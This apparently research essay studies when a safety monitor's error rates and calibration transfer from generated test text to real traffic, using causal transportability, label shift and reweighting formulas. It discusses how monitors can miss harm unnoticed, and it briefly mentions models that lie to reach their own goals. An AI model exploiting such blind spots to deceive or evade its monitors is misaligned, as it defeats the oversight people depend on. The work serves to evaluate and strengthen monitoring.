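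Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that finds a correct transport formula for a causal effect whenever one exists. They had published a necessary and sufficient condition the year before. These are completeness results, meaning that if the algorithm fails, no other method could succeed with the same diagram and the same kinds of data. A researcher who can defend further assumptions, such as that a treatment never makes anyone worse, may still be able to transfer the result.

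According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the theory also requires that both populations have the same variables and arrows, and that the researcher know which mechanisms may have changed. Pearl and Bareinboim exclude cases in which an arrow points in opposite directions in the two populations. That could matter for monitors, since a generator may start from a label and write text to fit it.

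### The test for a monitor's error rates

A monitor's miss rate, P\*(M ≤ τ | Y = 1), is a purely observational quantity rather than a causal effect, so it contains no do-operator. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) explain in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* that for such quantities, researchers rely mainly on the conditional independences in the selection diagram.

With X, Y, M and Z back in their meanings for monitors, the test is whether the score M is independent of S among inputs with the same label. If the label Y blocks every path from S to M, both error rates carry over unchanged. If Y and some measured features Z block every path together, the operator can recalculate the miss rate:

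P\*(M ≤ τ | Y = 1) = Σ_z P(M ≤ τ | Y = 1, z) P\*(z | Y = 1)

In the earlier example of a monitor whose miss rate depends on language, the weights are each language's share of the target's harmful inputs, not of all its traffic.

Without an experiment, however, the researcher can no longer delete arrows. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, that share a hidden cause. X affects Y, the mechanism for Y is the same in both populations, and S points only at X. A randomised experiment on X would give the same result in both populations. But among cases where X happens to be 1, the probability that Y is 1 is about 6% in the source and 34% in the target. The probabilities differ because X is a collider on the path S → X ← hidden cause → Y, so conditioning on X opens the path.

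The same thing can happen when an operator conditions on a monitor's label. Suppose the target has a stricter policy, so S points at Y, and a text's severity affects both its label and its score. Selecting the harmful inputs then opens the path S → Y ← severity → M. This is why a stricter policy raised the miss rate in the earlier example with borderline inputs.

Reweighting by the wrong feature can also repeat the fluency mistake. Suppose one platform has more paid accounts because it charges less. If determined attackers are more likely to pay, and also word their requests more carefully, account type is a collider between the platform and the attackers' determination. When the operator adjusts for account type, a miss rate that would have carried over unchanged becomes wrong.

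Comparing the two sets of data can't replace drawing a diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that a change in one mechanism can alter the distributions of many other variables, so the data do not show where the change began. Two populations can even have identical distributions but different mechanisms. If the operator knows where the change lies, the diagram can save a lot of work. In one of their examples with four variables, only the relation between two background variables changes. Researchers can then work out how to predict the third variable from the fourth in the target without measuring either there.

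### Bounds when no formula exists

If a diagram rules out an exact answer, more source data will not provide one, but the source data may still give an upper bound on the target error. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the highest error a classifier could have in any target population consistent with the diagram and the source data.

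Their method searches over possible mechanisms. If X and Y are yes-or-no variables and X affects Y, then Y follows one of four rules in any given case: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model only has to specify how often each rule applies, together with how X arises. If the diagram has no arrow from S to a variable, the frequencies for that variable must be the same in the target as in the source. A computer then finds the permitted frequencies that make the target error as large as possible. For larger problems, the researchers use neural networks to represent the mechanisms, which makes the search approximate in practice.

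One of their simulations compares three classifiers on two source populations and a target.

| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes of the label and one variable whose mechanism changes | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One effect of the label whose mechanism stays the same | 3% | 5% | 4% |

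The classifier with the lowest error in both sources is the worst in the target. Its error reaches about 90% in the worst target that the diagram permits, while the other two classifiers stay close to their source errors. An operator who chose by source error alone would pick the wrong one. However, the researchers knew the correct diagram because they designed these populations themselves. They also knew the diagram in their other main test, which used images of digits to which they had added colours. Error bounds for a monitor that reads free text would depend on a much less certain diagram.

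Bounds can also settle a choice without giving an exact rate. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), Park and Lee study a learner that has to choose among actions in a new environment, and they use bounds from other environments to rule out some actions before the learner tries them. Similarly, if one monitor's highest possible miss rate is below another's lowest possible miss rate, an operator who cares only about misses knows which to use.

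### What if nobody knows the true diagram?

The statistician Andrew Gelman debated these methods with Bareinboim on his blog. In *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings*, Gelman (2012) objects that causal diagrams focus on conditional independence, while the problems he works on have "little to no conditional independence". He prefers to estimate how much results vary between settings. For example, a researcher with measurements from 52 buildings can estimate how much buildings differ and use that to predict the measurement for a 53rd, with a suitable margin of error.

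A developer who has tested a monitor on many products could do the same. With only one synthetic test set and one target population, the developer cannot measure that variation and would have to guess its size. Gelman accepts such guesses when there is nothing better.

One commenter on the blog was harsher, estimating that anyone can defensibly claim to know the diagram in about 0% of real problems. Bareinboim replied that researchers don't need to know all of it. They can work with a class of diagrams that fit what they know, and if they can defend leaving out a single arrow, that may be enough for some conclusions. The guarantee is then conditional on the stated assumption. Gelman answered that his own methods offer conditional guarantees too.

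Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram. They argue that the analysis is still useful when knowledge is incomplete, because it shows which facts the conclusion depends on. This answers the charge of false certainty well, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. A cautious researcher will draw many arrows from S and often find that nothing transfers.

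Jalaldoust and Bareinboim treat the diagram as a "structured prior" rather than as the truth. Their procedure uses source data to build many candidate predictors, each based on a different guess about which mechanisms the populations share. It then chooses among them using a small set of labelled examples from the target population. For a monitor, even a small set with enough harmful examples may be hard to collect.

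Monitors have an advantage over medical treatments because people built the mechanism that produces the score. If the operator runs the same monitor on the same version of the monitored model, an identical conversation will get the same score in both populations, apart from any deliberate randomness. S therefore needs no arrow into M once the diagram includes everything the monitor reads. A result may still fail to carry over because of unrecorded features of the text that affect the score. If real users word their English requests differently from the generator, the path S → wording → M is open, and conditioning on the label and the language does not block it.

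## What changes when a generator, not a user, writes the inputs?

Tests on generated text usually differ from deployment in two ways. First, the wording and mix of the inputs differ because a language model wrote them. Second, the label may come before the text. A developer often chooses a label and has the generator write a text to fit it, whereas in deployment somebody reads a finished text and judges it. This second difference is easy to overlook because both procedures produce a list of labeled texts.

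Nobody seems to have published a selection diagram of a safety monitor. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) comes closest, with a diagram of a language model that grades other models' answers. Dashed arrows mark where the relation between the grades and a more trusted label may change with the model or the setting. The diagrams of monitors below are a new application of Pearl and Bareinboim's theory, and other researchers might draw them differently.

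### Does the label come before the text?

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives a rule for text data: whichever of the text and the label exists first is typically the cause, provided somebody produced the other in response to it. The label causes the text if writers state their intent and then write, whereas the text causes the label if other people read the text afterwards and judge the intent. The same classification task can therefore have either causal direction, depending on how the data were collected.

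*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction causal when a model predicts an effect from its cause, and anti-causal when it predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anti-causal because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the classifier infers the intended digit from that image.

The kind of change to expect depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, the mix of texts, P(X), may change while the probability of a label given the text, P(Y | X), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

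If the label causes the text, the base rate P(Y) may change while P(X | Y), the distribution of texts within each label, stays the same. This is label shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms.

Both patterns rest on the assumption that the process producing the effect does not depend on how common each cause is. Schölkopf and colleagues find this plausible for natural mechanisms such as gene splicing, which may work alike in several species. The assumption is less secure for people, and Jin and colleagues concede that someone who knows who will answer a question may adjust the question. Attackers also adjust their requests. If a service bans its careless misusers, harmful requests become both rarer and harder to spot.

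Even so, some evidence suggests that the direction matters for text. Jin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 published results on improving language systems with unlabelled data and about 30 on adapting them to new data. The results matched the theory's predictions for each direction.

### Instructions in testing, a rubric in use

Suppose a developer tells a generator to write a harmful request and records that instruction as the label. The label Y then affects the text X, which affects the monitor's output M, so the causal graph for the source population is Y → X → M. In deployment, someone labels the finished text by applying a rubric, a written standard for harm, so the graph for the target population is Y ← X → M.

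Combining the two would create a loop from the label to the text and back, so Pearl and Bareinboim exclude such reversals. Their theory therefore doesn't justify carrying over the miss rate, the false-positive rate, precision or calibration. Any of these might still happen to match, but the diagram gives no reason to expect it.

The instruction given to the generator and the rubric's verdict on the resulting text are separate variables. The instruction affects the text, and the text determines the verdict. The developer has measured how often the monitor misses texts that came from a harmful instruction, but the operator wants to know how often it misses texts that the rubric counts as harmful.

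A monitor's miss rate on the same texts can differ depending on whether they are labeled by the generator's instructions or by the rubric. Suppose the generator receives 1,000 harmful instructions but waters down 100 of the requests until they are harmless. The monitor misses 45 of the 900 harmful requests and correctly passes 95 of the 100 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 14% (140 of 1,000) if the requests are labeled by instruction, but 5% (45 of 900) if they are labeled by the rubric. Instruction labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the generator writes something harmful under a harmless instruction and the monitor passes it, the miss is scored as a correct answer.

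*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a similar confusion over the phrase "legal tasks". The phrase doesn't specify which cases belong in a benchmark or in a law firm's work, but people assume that the benchmark score transfers to the firm because both involve legal tasks. "Harmful requests" is just as vague until someone specifies who decides what is harmful, and when.

The reversal does no harm if the instruction and the rubric agree on every text. As *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, when the input fully determines the label, P(Y | X) can stay the same even if the label causes the input. A developer can achieve this by labelling the generated texts with the rubric and ignoring the instructions. McKenzie and colleagues partly did this, since GPT-4o rated the stakes of their generated texts as well as those of the real conversations in their test sets. *Probing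 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses their generated pairs to train probes and tests them on real conversations that GPT-4o labelled afterwards.

Relabelling does not remove the patterns that the generator introduces. An instruction to write something harmful can affect the wording as well as the content, and a monitor may learn to respond to the wording. Medical researchers have a similar problem with "shortcut" predictors, which are associated with the outcome but specific to one site. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's watermark on heart tracings.

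### One rubric for both populations

If the same rubric labels the texts in both populations, the arrows point the same way in both: S → X, X → Y and X → M. This is covariate shift, where the mix of texts differs but an identical text gets the same label and score in both populations.

Neither error rate carries over unchanged, because the path S → X → M stays open when we condition on the label. Precision and calibration aren't guaranteed to carry over either, because the path S → X → Y stays open when we condition on the score.

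| Kind of text | Share the monitor flags | Share of its class in the generated test | Share of its class in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful, veiled | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Harmless, ordinary | 0.5% | 98% | 90% |
| Harmless, but alarming | 20% | 2% | 10% |

The miss rate is 5.8% in the generated test and 21% in real traffic, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.89% to 2.45%. The operator can calculate the new rates from the old ones if the test set contained every kind of text and the monitor errs equally often within each kind in both populations.

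Knowing the new base rate would not be enough to predict the monitor's error rates. *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) discusses a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitment. Suppose each condition holds independently on half of all days, so that he plays on 25% of days. A forecaster who predicts golf on every pleasant day is wrong on a third of the days without golf.

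Now suppose golf becomes more common and is played on 40% of days. If this is because 80% of days are now pleasant, the false-positive rate rises to 67%. If it is because the golfer is now free on 80% of days, the false-positive rate falls to 17%. The base rate is 40% in both cases. Fawcett and Flach accept that when the inputs cause the label, a change in the base rate will probably change the error rates.

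Calibration seems to do better. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift, as long as every input in the target could also have occurred in the source. Perfect calibration here is a demanding condition, because the score must equal the true probability for each input, not only on average across all inputs with the same score.

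Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.8 to some English and some Polish inputs, and that 90% of those English inputs and 70% of those Polish inputs are harmful. If there are equal numbers of each, 80% are harmful overall, which matches the score. If nine in ten are English, 88% are harmful, and the monitor is no longer calibrated.

Many rubrics give each text a definite verdict, so the true probability of harm is always 0 or 1. Only a monitor that never makes a mistake could then satisfy the theorem's condition. For any real monitor, calibration is guaranteed to hold on the new inputs only if the scores are calibrated separately within each kind of text whose share changes. Precision can change even then, because it also depends on how many flagged inputs have very high scores and how many score just above the threshold.

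Even under covariate shift, a monitor trained on generated text may not be the right one for real text. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model with limited training data may learn a simple rule that fits well on inputs that are common in the training data and badly on others.

A developer who already has real, unlabelled text can avoid the difference in mix by having a language model label that text instead of writing new text. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), which is mainly about training classifiers, recommends this on theoretical grounds. The labelling model still makes mistakes, so a selection arrow into the label may be necessary.

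### A hidden fact as the label

Sometimes the text alone doesn't determine the label. A nurse and a poisoner might send the same question about sedative doses, and a false statement by an AI system might be a lie or an honest mistake. If the label records the intent or deception behind the text, it is a cause of the text, so the diagram is Y → X → M. An instruction to lie in the source then plays the same role as a real motive in the target, and the arrows point the same way in both.

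If the populations differ only in how often the hidden fact Y occurs, S points only at Y. Conditioning on Y blocks the path S → Y → X → M, so both error rates carry over. Precision and calibration do not carry over, because S affects Y directly, but the operator can correct both using the new base rate. For example, a score of 0.8 that is calibrated on a test set where half the inputs are harmful corresponds to about a 0.04% probability of harm in a population where 1 input in 10,000 is harmful.

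Fawcett and Flach give an epidemic as an example of this pattern. More people become infected, but the infection causes the same symptoms unless the organism mutates. In their example of mobile-phone fraud, however, there are several types of fraudster, and if one type grows faster than the others, the error rates change even though the fraud still causes the behaviour. A popular new jailbreak could change a monitor's error rates in the same way.

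The generator may also express the hidden fact differently from how real people or systems do. A model that has been told to lie may lie more obviously than one that lies to reach a goal of its own. The graph then has an arrow from S to X as well as from S to Y. The path S → X → M is open given the label, so neither error rate carries over. P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) both change, so neither label shift nor covariate shift applies.

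An arrow from S to X does not distinguish large differences from small ones. Schölkopf and colleagues object that the conditional independences used in transportability cannot represent every kind of stability they consider. For example, a mechanism might keep its form while only the random variation around it changes, as when a generator produces the usual kinds of lies but with less variety. They show that some transfer is possible in such cases, assuming the variation is added to the mechanism's output. That assumption makes sense for a physical measurement, but it is hard to say what adding variation to a sentence would mean.

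This is hard to check on real traffic because the operator can't observe intent. People would have to label each input by reading the text and guessing the intent behind it. Those labels would depend on the text, whereas in testing the generator writes the text to fit a label.

| How the labels arise and what differs | Arrows from S | Miss rate and false-positive rate | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
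| Instruction in the source, rubric in the target | No single diagram | No licence for either | No licence | No licence |
| Same rubric, different mix of texts | S → X | Both may change; recalculation possible with overlap | May change; recalculation possible with overlap | Holds only if scores are calibrated within each kind of text |
| Hidden fact, different frequency | S → Y | Both carry over | Changes; the new base rate corrects it | Changes; the new base rate corrects it |
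| Hidden fact, different frequency and expression | S → Y and S → X | No licence for either | No licence | No licence |

### New model versions and discarded examples

For an activation probe, the path from text to score is X → activations → M. If the developer updates the monitored model, S points at the activations, and conditioning on the label does not block the path from S to the score. The update can therefore change both error rates, even under label shift.

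The problem is worse when the monitor checks the AI system's own conduct, because the monitored model also writes the text the monitor reads. A new version of the model may misbehave more or less often, express its misbehaviour differently and represent it differently internally. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated their quality grader on one model's answers and found that it stayed accurate on average for three other versions of the system, but not for one designed to be unhelpful.

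The definition of harm can also change, which adds an arrow from S to Y. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tests safety probes on new datasets that differ in style and in what counts as permitted, and reports low precision but high recall at the original threshold. A narrower definition of harm, a lower base rate, or harmless texts that look more alarming could each explain this pattern, and the error rates alone are not enough to tell which.

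Discarding ambiguous examples creates a difference through sampling, which a causal diagram shows with a different kind of arrow. Pearl and Bareinboim deal only with differences that exist in the populations themselves, not those that researchers create by sampling. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* marks sampling differences with an arrow into a selection node instead of out of one. One diagram can contain both kinds of arrow.

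McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each text's stakes from 1 to 10 and its own confidence on the same scale. They removed texts with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Whether a text entered the dataset therefore depended on its content, through these ratings. The measured error rates describe only the texts that the filter kept.

Reweighting can't fix this, because the discarded kinds of text are missing from the source. The developer can only calculate a range for the monitor's miss rate in real traffic. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the clearly harmful texts in the test set, and 20% of the harmful texts in real traffic are the ambiguous kind that the filter removed. If the 5% also holds for clearly harmful texts in real traffic, the true miss rate is between 4%, if the monitor catches every ambiguous text, and 24%, if it catches none.

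The filter does remove many of the texts on which an instruction and a rubric would disagree, so the reversed causal direction matters less for the texts that remain.

### Evidence from medical prediction models

Van Amsterdam applies the same distinction to medicine. Prognosis is usually causal prediction, since factors such as age and cholesterol help cause a heart attack. Diagnosis is usually anti-causal, since the disease causes the symptoms. If only the distribution of the cause changes, a prognostic model should keep its calibration and a diagnostic model should keep its discrimination. In a third case, a shared cause such as smoking produces both yellow fingers and lung cancer, and a change in the number of smokers may alter both calibration and discrimination.

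A simulation illustrates the first two patterns in three settings: a screening programme, a family doctor's practice and a hospital. For prognosis, each patient has a true risk that the model can calculate from a measured feature. The average risk is 9% in screening and 33% in each of the other settings, but risks vary less among the hospital patients. The best possible AUC is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in the family doctor's practice and 0.61 in the hospital. In all three settings, an average of 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome.

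In the diagnosis example, the disease raises a test reading by one standard deviation, and 20%, 33% or 50% of patients have it, depending on the setting. The AUC is about 0.76 in every setting. However, a reading halfway between the averages for sick and healthy people means a 20% chance of disease in screening and a 50% chance in the hospital. A model trained on screening patients would badly underestimate the risk for hospital patients.

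Van Amsterdam then used an existing review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, which had the necessary information for 1,170 validations of 342 models. The comparison uses the relative change in how far the AUC exceeds 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a loss of 20%. The variance of this change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

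That is the predicted direction, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, concern diagnosis, so a few unusual studies could change the result. Prognostic models may also vary more for other reasons, such as differences in how long researchers followed the patients. The review had no figures on calibration, so half of the theory remains untested. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that sorting models into prognostic and diagnostic may be too crude, and that the spectrum effect makes the accuracy of real diagnostic tests vary with prevalence.

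Van Calster and colleagues describe a tendency for calibration to worsen more than discrimination in new settings. The theory fits this less well, since many medical models are prognostic. One likely reason is that real models leave out important causes of disease. Their predictions are then right on average for a group of patients but wrong for some individuals, and the average is no longer right when the mix of patients changes. A monitor that reads free text has the same weakness.

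### When neither measure changes

Van Amsterdam argues that finding both discrimination and calibration unchanged in a second population is weaker evidence of a monitor's robustness than finding a change in one of them, though a developer might take it as the best possible result. If a diagnostic test keeps its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic with many more sick patients, its predicted probabilities should be too low. If they are still correct, the clinic probably didn't have many more sick patients, so the second study was an easy test.

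By Bayes' rule, if the scores have the same distribution within each label in both populations, and the probability of harm at each score is also the same, then the base rate must be the same. Scores and labels therefore have the same joint distribution in both populations, so the second population was no harder for the monitor than the first. The AUC can stay the same even when these distributions differ, because two opposite changes in the mix of risks can cancel out.

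This reasoning assumes that the populations' base rates could have differed, but benchmark designers often make them equal. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on a set of generated texts and a set of real texts, each with 50% harmful inputs. If the error rates and calibration are the same on both sets, the developer has good evidence that the change of author doesn't affect the monitor's performance, at least for the kinds of text in the two sets.

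## How can error rates be recalculated for a new population?

An operator usually has the developer's labelled validation set and a large store of unlabelled inputs from their own service. Statistical formulas can combine the two to estimate error rates on the service without labelling its inputs. The right formula depends on what the two populations share. Covariate shift, which assumes that a given input has the same chance of each label in both populations, is the natural assumption if one rubric labels finished texts in both. Label shift, which assumes that inputs with a given label are distributed the same way in both, may fit better if the label is a hidden fact such as intent.

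### Using unlabelled inputs under covariate shift

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, estimate how well a medical model performs on patients with no recorded outcomes. Like the later work on meta-analysis, they rely on two conditions, overlap and the label condition. For a monitor, the label condition is that an input x has the same probability of being harmful, p(x), in both populations.

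The catch rate is one minus the miss rate. The operator can run the monitor on the target inputs and see which ones it flags, but not which ones are harmful. If the label condition holds, p(x) can stand in for the missing labels. The meta-analysis paper by Steingrimsson and colleagues gives the resulting formula:

target catch rate = sum of p(x) over the flagged target inputs ÷ sum of p(x) over all target inputs

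The numerator is the expected number of harmful inputs among those the monitor flagged, and the denominator is the expected number in the whole target sample. Replacing p(x) with 1 − p(x) in both sums gives the false-positive rate. The average of p(x) over the flagged inputs is the precision.

Here is an invented sample of 10,000 target inputs, simplified so that all inputs of one kind have the same p(x).

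| Kind of input | Number | p(x) | Expected harmful | Flagged | Expected harmful among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 20% | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 9,890 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 38.9 | 90 | 15.05 |

The estimated catch rate is 15.05 ÷ 38.9, or 39%. But if p(x) for ordinary inputs is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the estimate rises to 50%. An operator would need thousands of labelled ordinary inputs to tell those two probabilities apart, so this method is unreliable when harm is rare.

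The operator also needs a source for p(x) other than the monitor's own score. If the operator used that score as p(x), a harmful input scored near zero would count as almost certainly harmless, and the formula would leave out the misses it is meant to measure.

### Reweighting the validation set

The same two conditions allow a different calculation, which uses the labelled source inputs and gives more weight to those that resemble the target:

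target catch rate = sum of w(x) over the flagged harmful source inputs ÷ sum of w(x) over all harmful source inputs

The weight w(x) is the odds that an input like x comes from the target rather than the source. To estimate it, the operator mixes the two sets of inputs and trains a classifier to predict which set each input came from. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the target, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Changing the relative sizes of the two sets multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

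Suppose a monitor misses 10% of short harmful inputs and 60% of long ones. In the validation set, 90% of both harmful and harmless inputs are short, so the overall miss rate is 15%. On the operator's service, half of the inputs are short. Short inputs therefore get a weight of 50 ÷ 90, or 5/9, and long inputs get 50 ÷ 10, or 5.

| | Harmful inputs in validation | Missed | Weight | Weighted harmful | Weighted missed |
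|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900 | 90 | 5/9 | 500 | 50 |
| Long | 100 | 60 | 5 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | | 1,000 | 350 |

The recalculated miss rate is 35%, more than twice the measured one.

If the validation set had contained no long inputs, the overlap condition would have failed and no weighting could have produced this answer. The miss rate on short inputs is 10%, but the true rate on the new population could have been anywhere from 5% to 55%.

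The example also uses length as the only feature, which makes the label condition much stronger. A long input must be as likely to be harmful on the service as in the validation set. That can't be true if the developer made half of the validation set harmful. The estimate is still correct if harm is rarer on the service by the same factor at every length, because the factor cancels. It is wrong if attackers prefer long inputs. If 80% of the harmful inputs on the service are long, the miss rate is 50%, even though only half of the traffic is long. At each length, the monitor must also miss the same share of harmful inputs in both populations.

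An operator who knows the target's base rate from another source can relax the label condition. Steingrimsson and colleagues assume that moving to the target multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every input, and they solve for the factor that reproduces the known base rate. If the factor is one tenth, a probability of 90% falls to 47%, and one of 20% falls to 2.4%. The more obviously harmful inputs therefore count for relatively more in the new catch rate. The assumption of a single factor would be wrong if attackers on the service preferred one kind of request.

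### Which features matter?

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh call a feature a "prediction error modifier" if a model's error varies with it. In the example, length is an error modifier. If the monitor missed 15% of harmful inputs at every length, a change in the mix of lengths alone would leave the miss rate at 15%. A feature can modify one kind of error and not another, so an operator may need to adjust the miss rate for length but not the false-positive rate.

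The monitor doesn't have to be a good model of harm, because the calculation only estimates how often a fixed monitor errs. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh illustrate this with a simulation in which outcomes become noisier as a single feature increases, and the target population has more cases with high values of that feature. They fitted one model with the correct curved shape and another that wrongly assumed a straight line, and measured each model's mean squared error.

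| Model | Error in the source | True error in the target | Weighted estimate of target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shape | 22.5 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Wrong shape | 34.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Even the correct model had twice the error in the target population, because that population contains more cases that are hard to predict. Weighting recovered the true error for both models. However, the researchers used the correct form for the classifier that produced the weights, which an operator working with real text could not do.

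A "doubly robust" estimator uses both the weights and p(x), but needs only one of them to be right. It first sums the estimated p(x) over the flagged target inputs. For each flagged source input, it then subtracts the estimated p(x) from the true label, multiplies the difference by the input's weight, and adds the result to the sum. If p(x) is correct, these differences average out to zero. If p(x) is wrong but the weights are right, the differences correct the error. The estimator calculates the denominator in the same way. This protects against a poor estimate of either the weights or p(x), but not against a failure of overlap or of the label condition.

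### Correcting the base rate under label shift

Under label shift the catch rate and the false-positive rate carry over, and the operator lacks only the base rate. The flag rate is enough to find it. Every flag falls on either a harmful or a harmless input, so

flag rate = catch rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

and therefore

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

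This correction comes from medical screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gives the adjustment. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops the same idea for machine learning and for any number of classes. Its example is a pneumonia model that normally predicts the disease in 0.1% of patients and suddenly predicts it in 5% in January. The correction can work even if the model is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. With two classes, the model only has to flag sick and healthy people at different rates, and the source data must contain both.

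If a monitor has a catch rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.2% of a service's traffic, the base rate is (1.2% − 1%) ÷ (85% − 1%), or about 0.24%. Precision is then about 17%. An operator who took the flag rate as the base rate would overestimate the share of traffic that is harmful by a factor of five.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. If the true catch rate were 70%, the base rate would be 0.29% and precision would still be about 17%. But if the true false-positive rate were 0.8%, the base rate would be 0.48% and precision 34%, and at 1.2% both would be zero. A developer who measures a rate of 1% on 5,000 harmless inputs has a margin of error of about ±0.28 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a service that has no harmful inputs. To estimate the base rate to within 0.05 points, the developer would need more than 200,000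 harmless inputs. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, whose software makes the same correction for disease surveys, warns that exact error rates are very hard to obtain. It offers three methods for including this uncertainty in the estimated prevalence.

Lipton and colleagues recommend a validation set with equal numbers of each class when nothing is known about the target population. That suits their general problem, but a monitor's operator knows that harm is rare. If the aim is to estimate the base rate, the developer should therefore put most of the labelling effort into harmless inputs.

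*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes another family of methods, which look for the class frequencies that make the classifier's whole set of predictions on the target most likely. It also describes a variant of Lipton and colleagues' correction that pulls the estimate towards no change in the base rate. This makes the estimate more stable, but the variant would be a poor choice for a monitor that moves from a benchmark with 50% harmful inputs to a service with 0.01%.

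### A negative base rate

Under label shift, the flag rate must lie between the false-positive rate and the catch rate. If the monitor flags only 0.6% of the traffic, the formula gives a base rate of −0.48%, which is impossible. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, tells users that an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the error rates they entered. If the flag rate is below the validated false-positive rate by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of the two rates did not carry over.

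Lipton and colleagues set negative class weights to zero before they retrain a classifier, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for making mistakes. This is sensible for training, but if an operator's software does the same to a negative estimate of the base rate, the operator will see a reassuring zero instead of evidence that something is wrong.

A positive estimate is much weaker evidence in the other direction. Karne's thresholds, which flagged 1% of harmless prompts in one collection of real conversations, flagged at least 2% in another. Even if every prompt were harmless, a flag rate of 2% would lead the formula to estimate a base rate of 1.2%, given a catch rate of 85%.

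For a stricter check, the operator can repeat the calculation at several thresholds, since the base rate should come out the same each time. Suppose a higher threshold has a catch rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a base rate of 0.24%, the monitor should flag about 0.24% of traffic at that threshold. If it flags 0.15%, the estimated base rate is only 0.08%, so the catch rate or false-positive rate must have changed for at least one of the two thresholds.

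### When the base rate and the mix of inputs both change

On a real service, harm may be rarer than in the validation set and also take different forms. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assumption for this case. It divides the features into group features, such as a patient's age, and other features, such as symptoms. The numbers of sick and healthy patients of each age can differ freely between the two populations, but patients of the same age and health status must have the same distribution of symptoms in both.

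A monitor's inputs could be grouped by length. The operator can then apply the base-rate correction separately to short and long inputs, which also shows how the harmful inputs divide between the two groups. In this example, the monitor has the same catch rates for short and long inputs as before, but a different service sends it mostly short inputs.

| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
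| Share of traffic | 90% | 10% |
| Catch rate in validation | 90% | 40% |
| False-positive rate in validation | 1% | 1% |
| Flag rate on the service | 1.09% | 1.35% |
| Estimated base rate | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Estimated share of all harmful inputs | 50% | 50% |

The miss rate is 35%. The traffic has the same mix of lengths as the validation set in the earlier example, so reweighting by length would have left the estimate at 15%. The correction reveals the higher miss rate because the monitor flags more long inputs than their false-positive rate explains. Like the base-rate formula, the correction is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the true rate for long inputs on the service is 1.2%, the estimated miss rate falls to 25%.

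For features with many values, Cheng and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a positive label given the features can differ between the populations by a linear function of the group features. This difference is zero under covariate shift and constant under label shift. The model is identifiable if the features never determine the label with certainty in the source population and the remaining features help predict the label within enough of the groups.

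The researchers first fit a regression on the source data to estimate the probability of each label. They then choose the size of the change that makes the reweighted source look most like the unlabelled target, and use it to estimate the catch rate, false-positive rate and AUC in the target. In simulations with this kind of shift, the method did better than the alternatives they compared. They also tested it on a partly artificial dataset of bird images, but not on text. The method requires that the label is never certain. A rubric that gives every text a definite verdict would violate this requirement, at least if the features included the whole text.

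### Too many features

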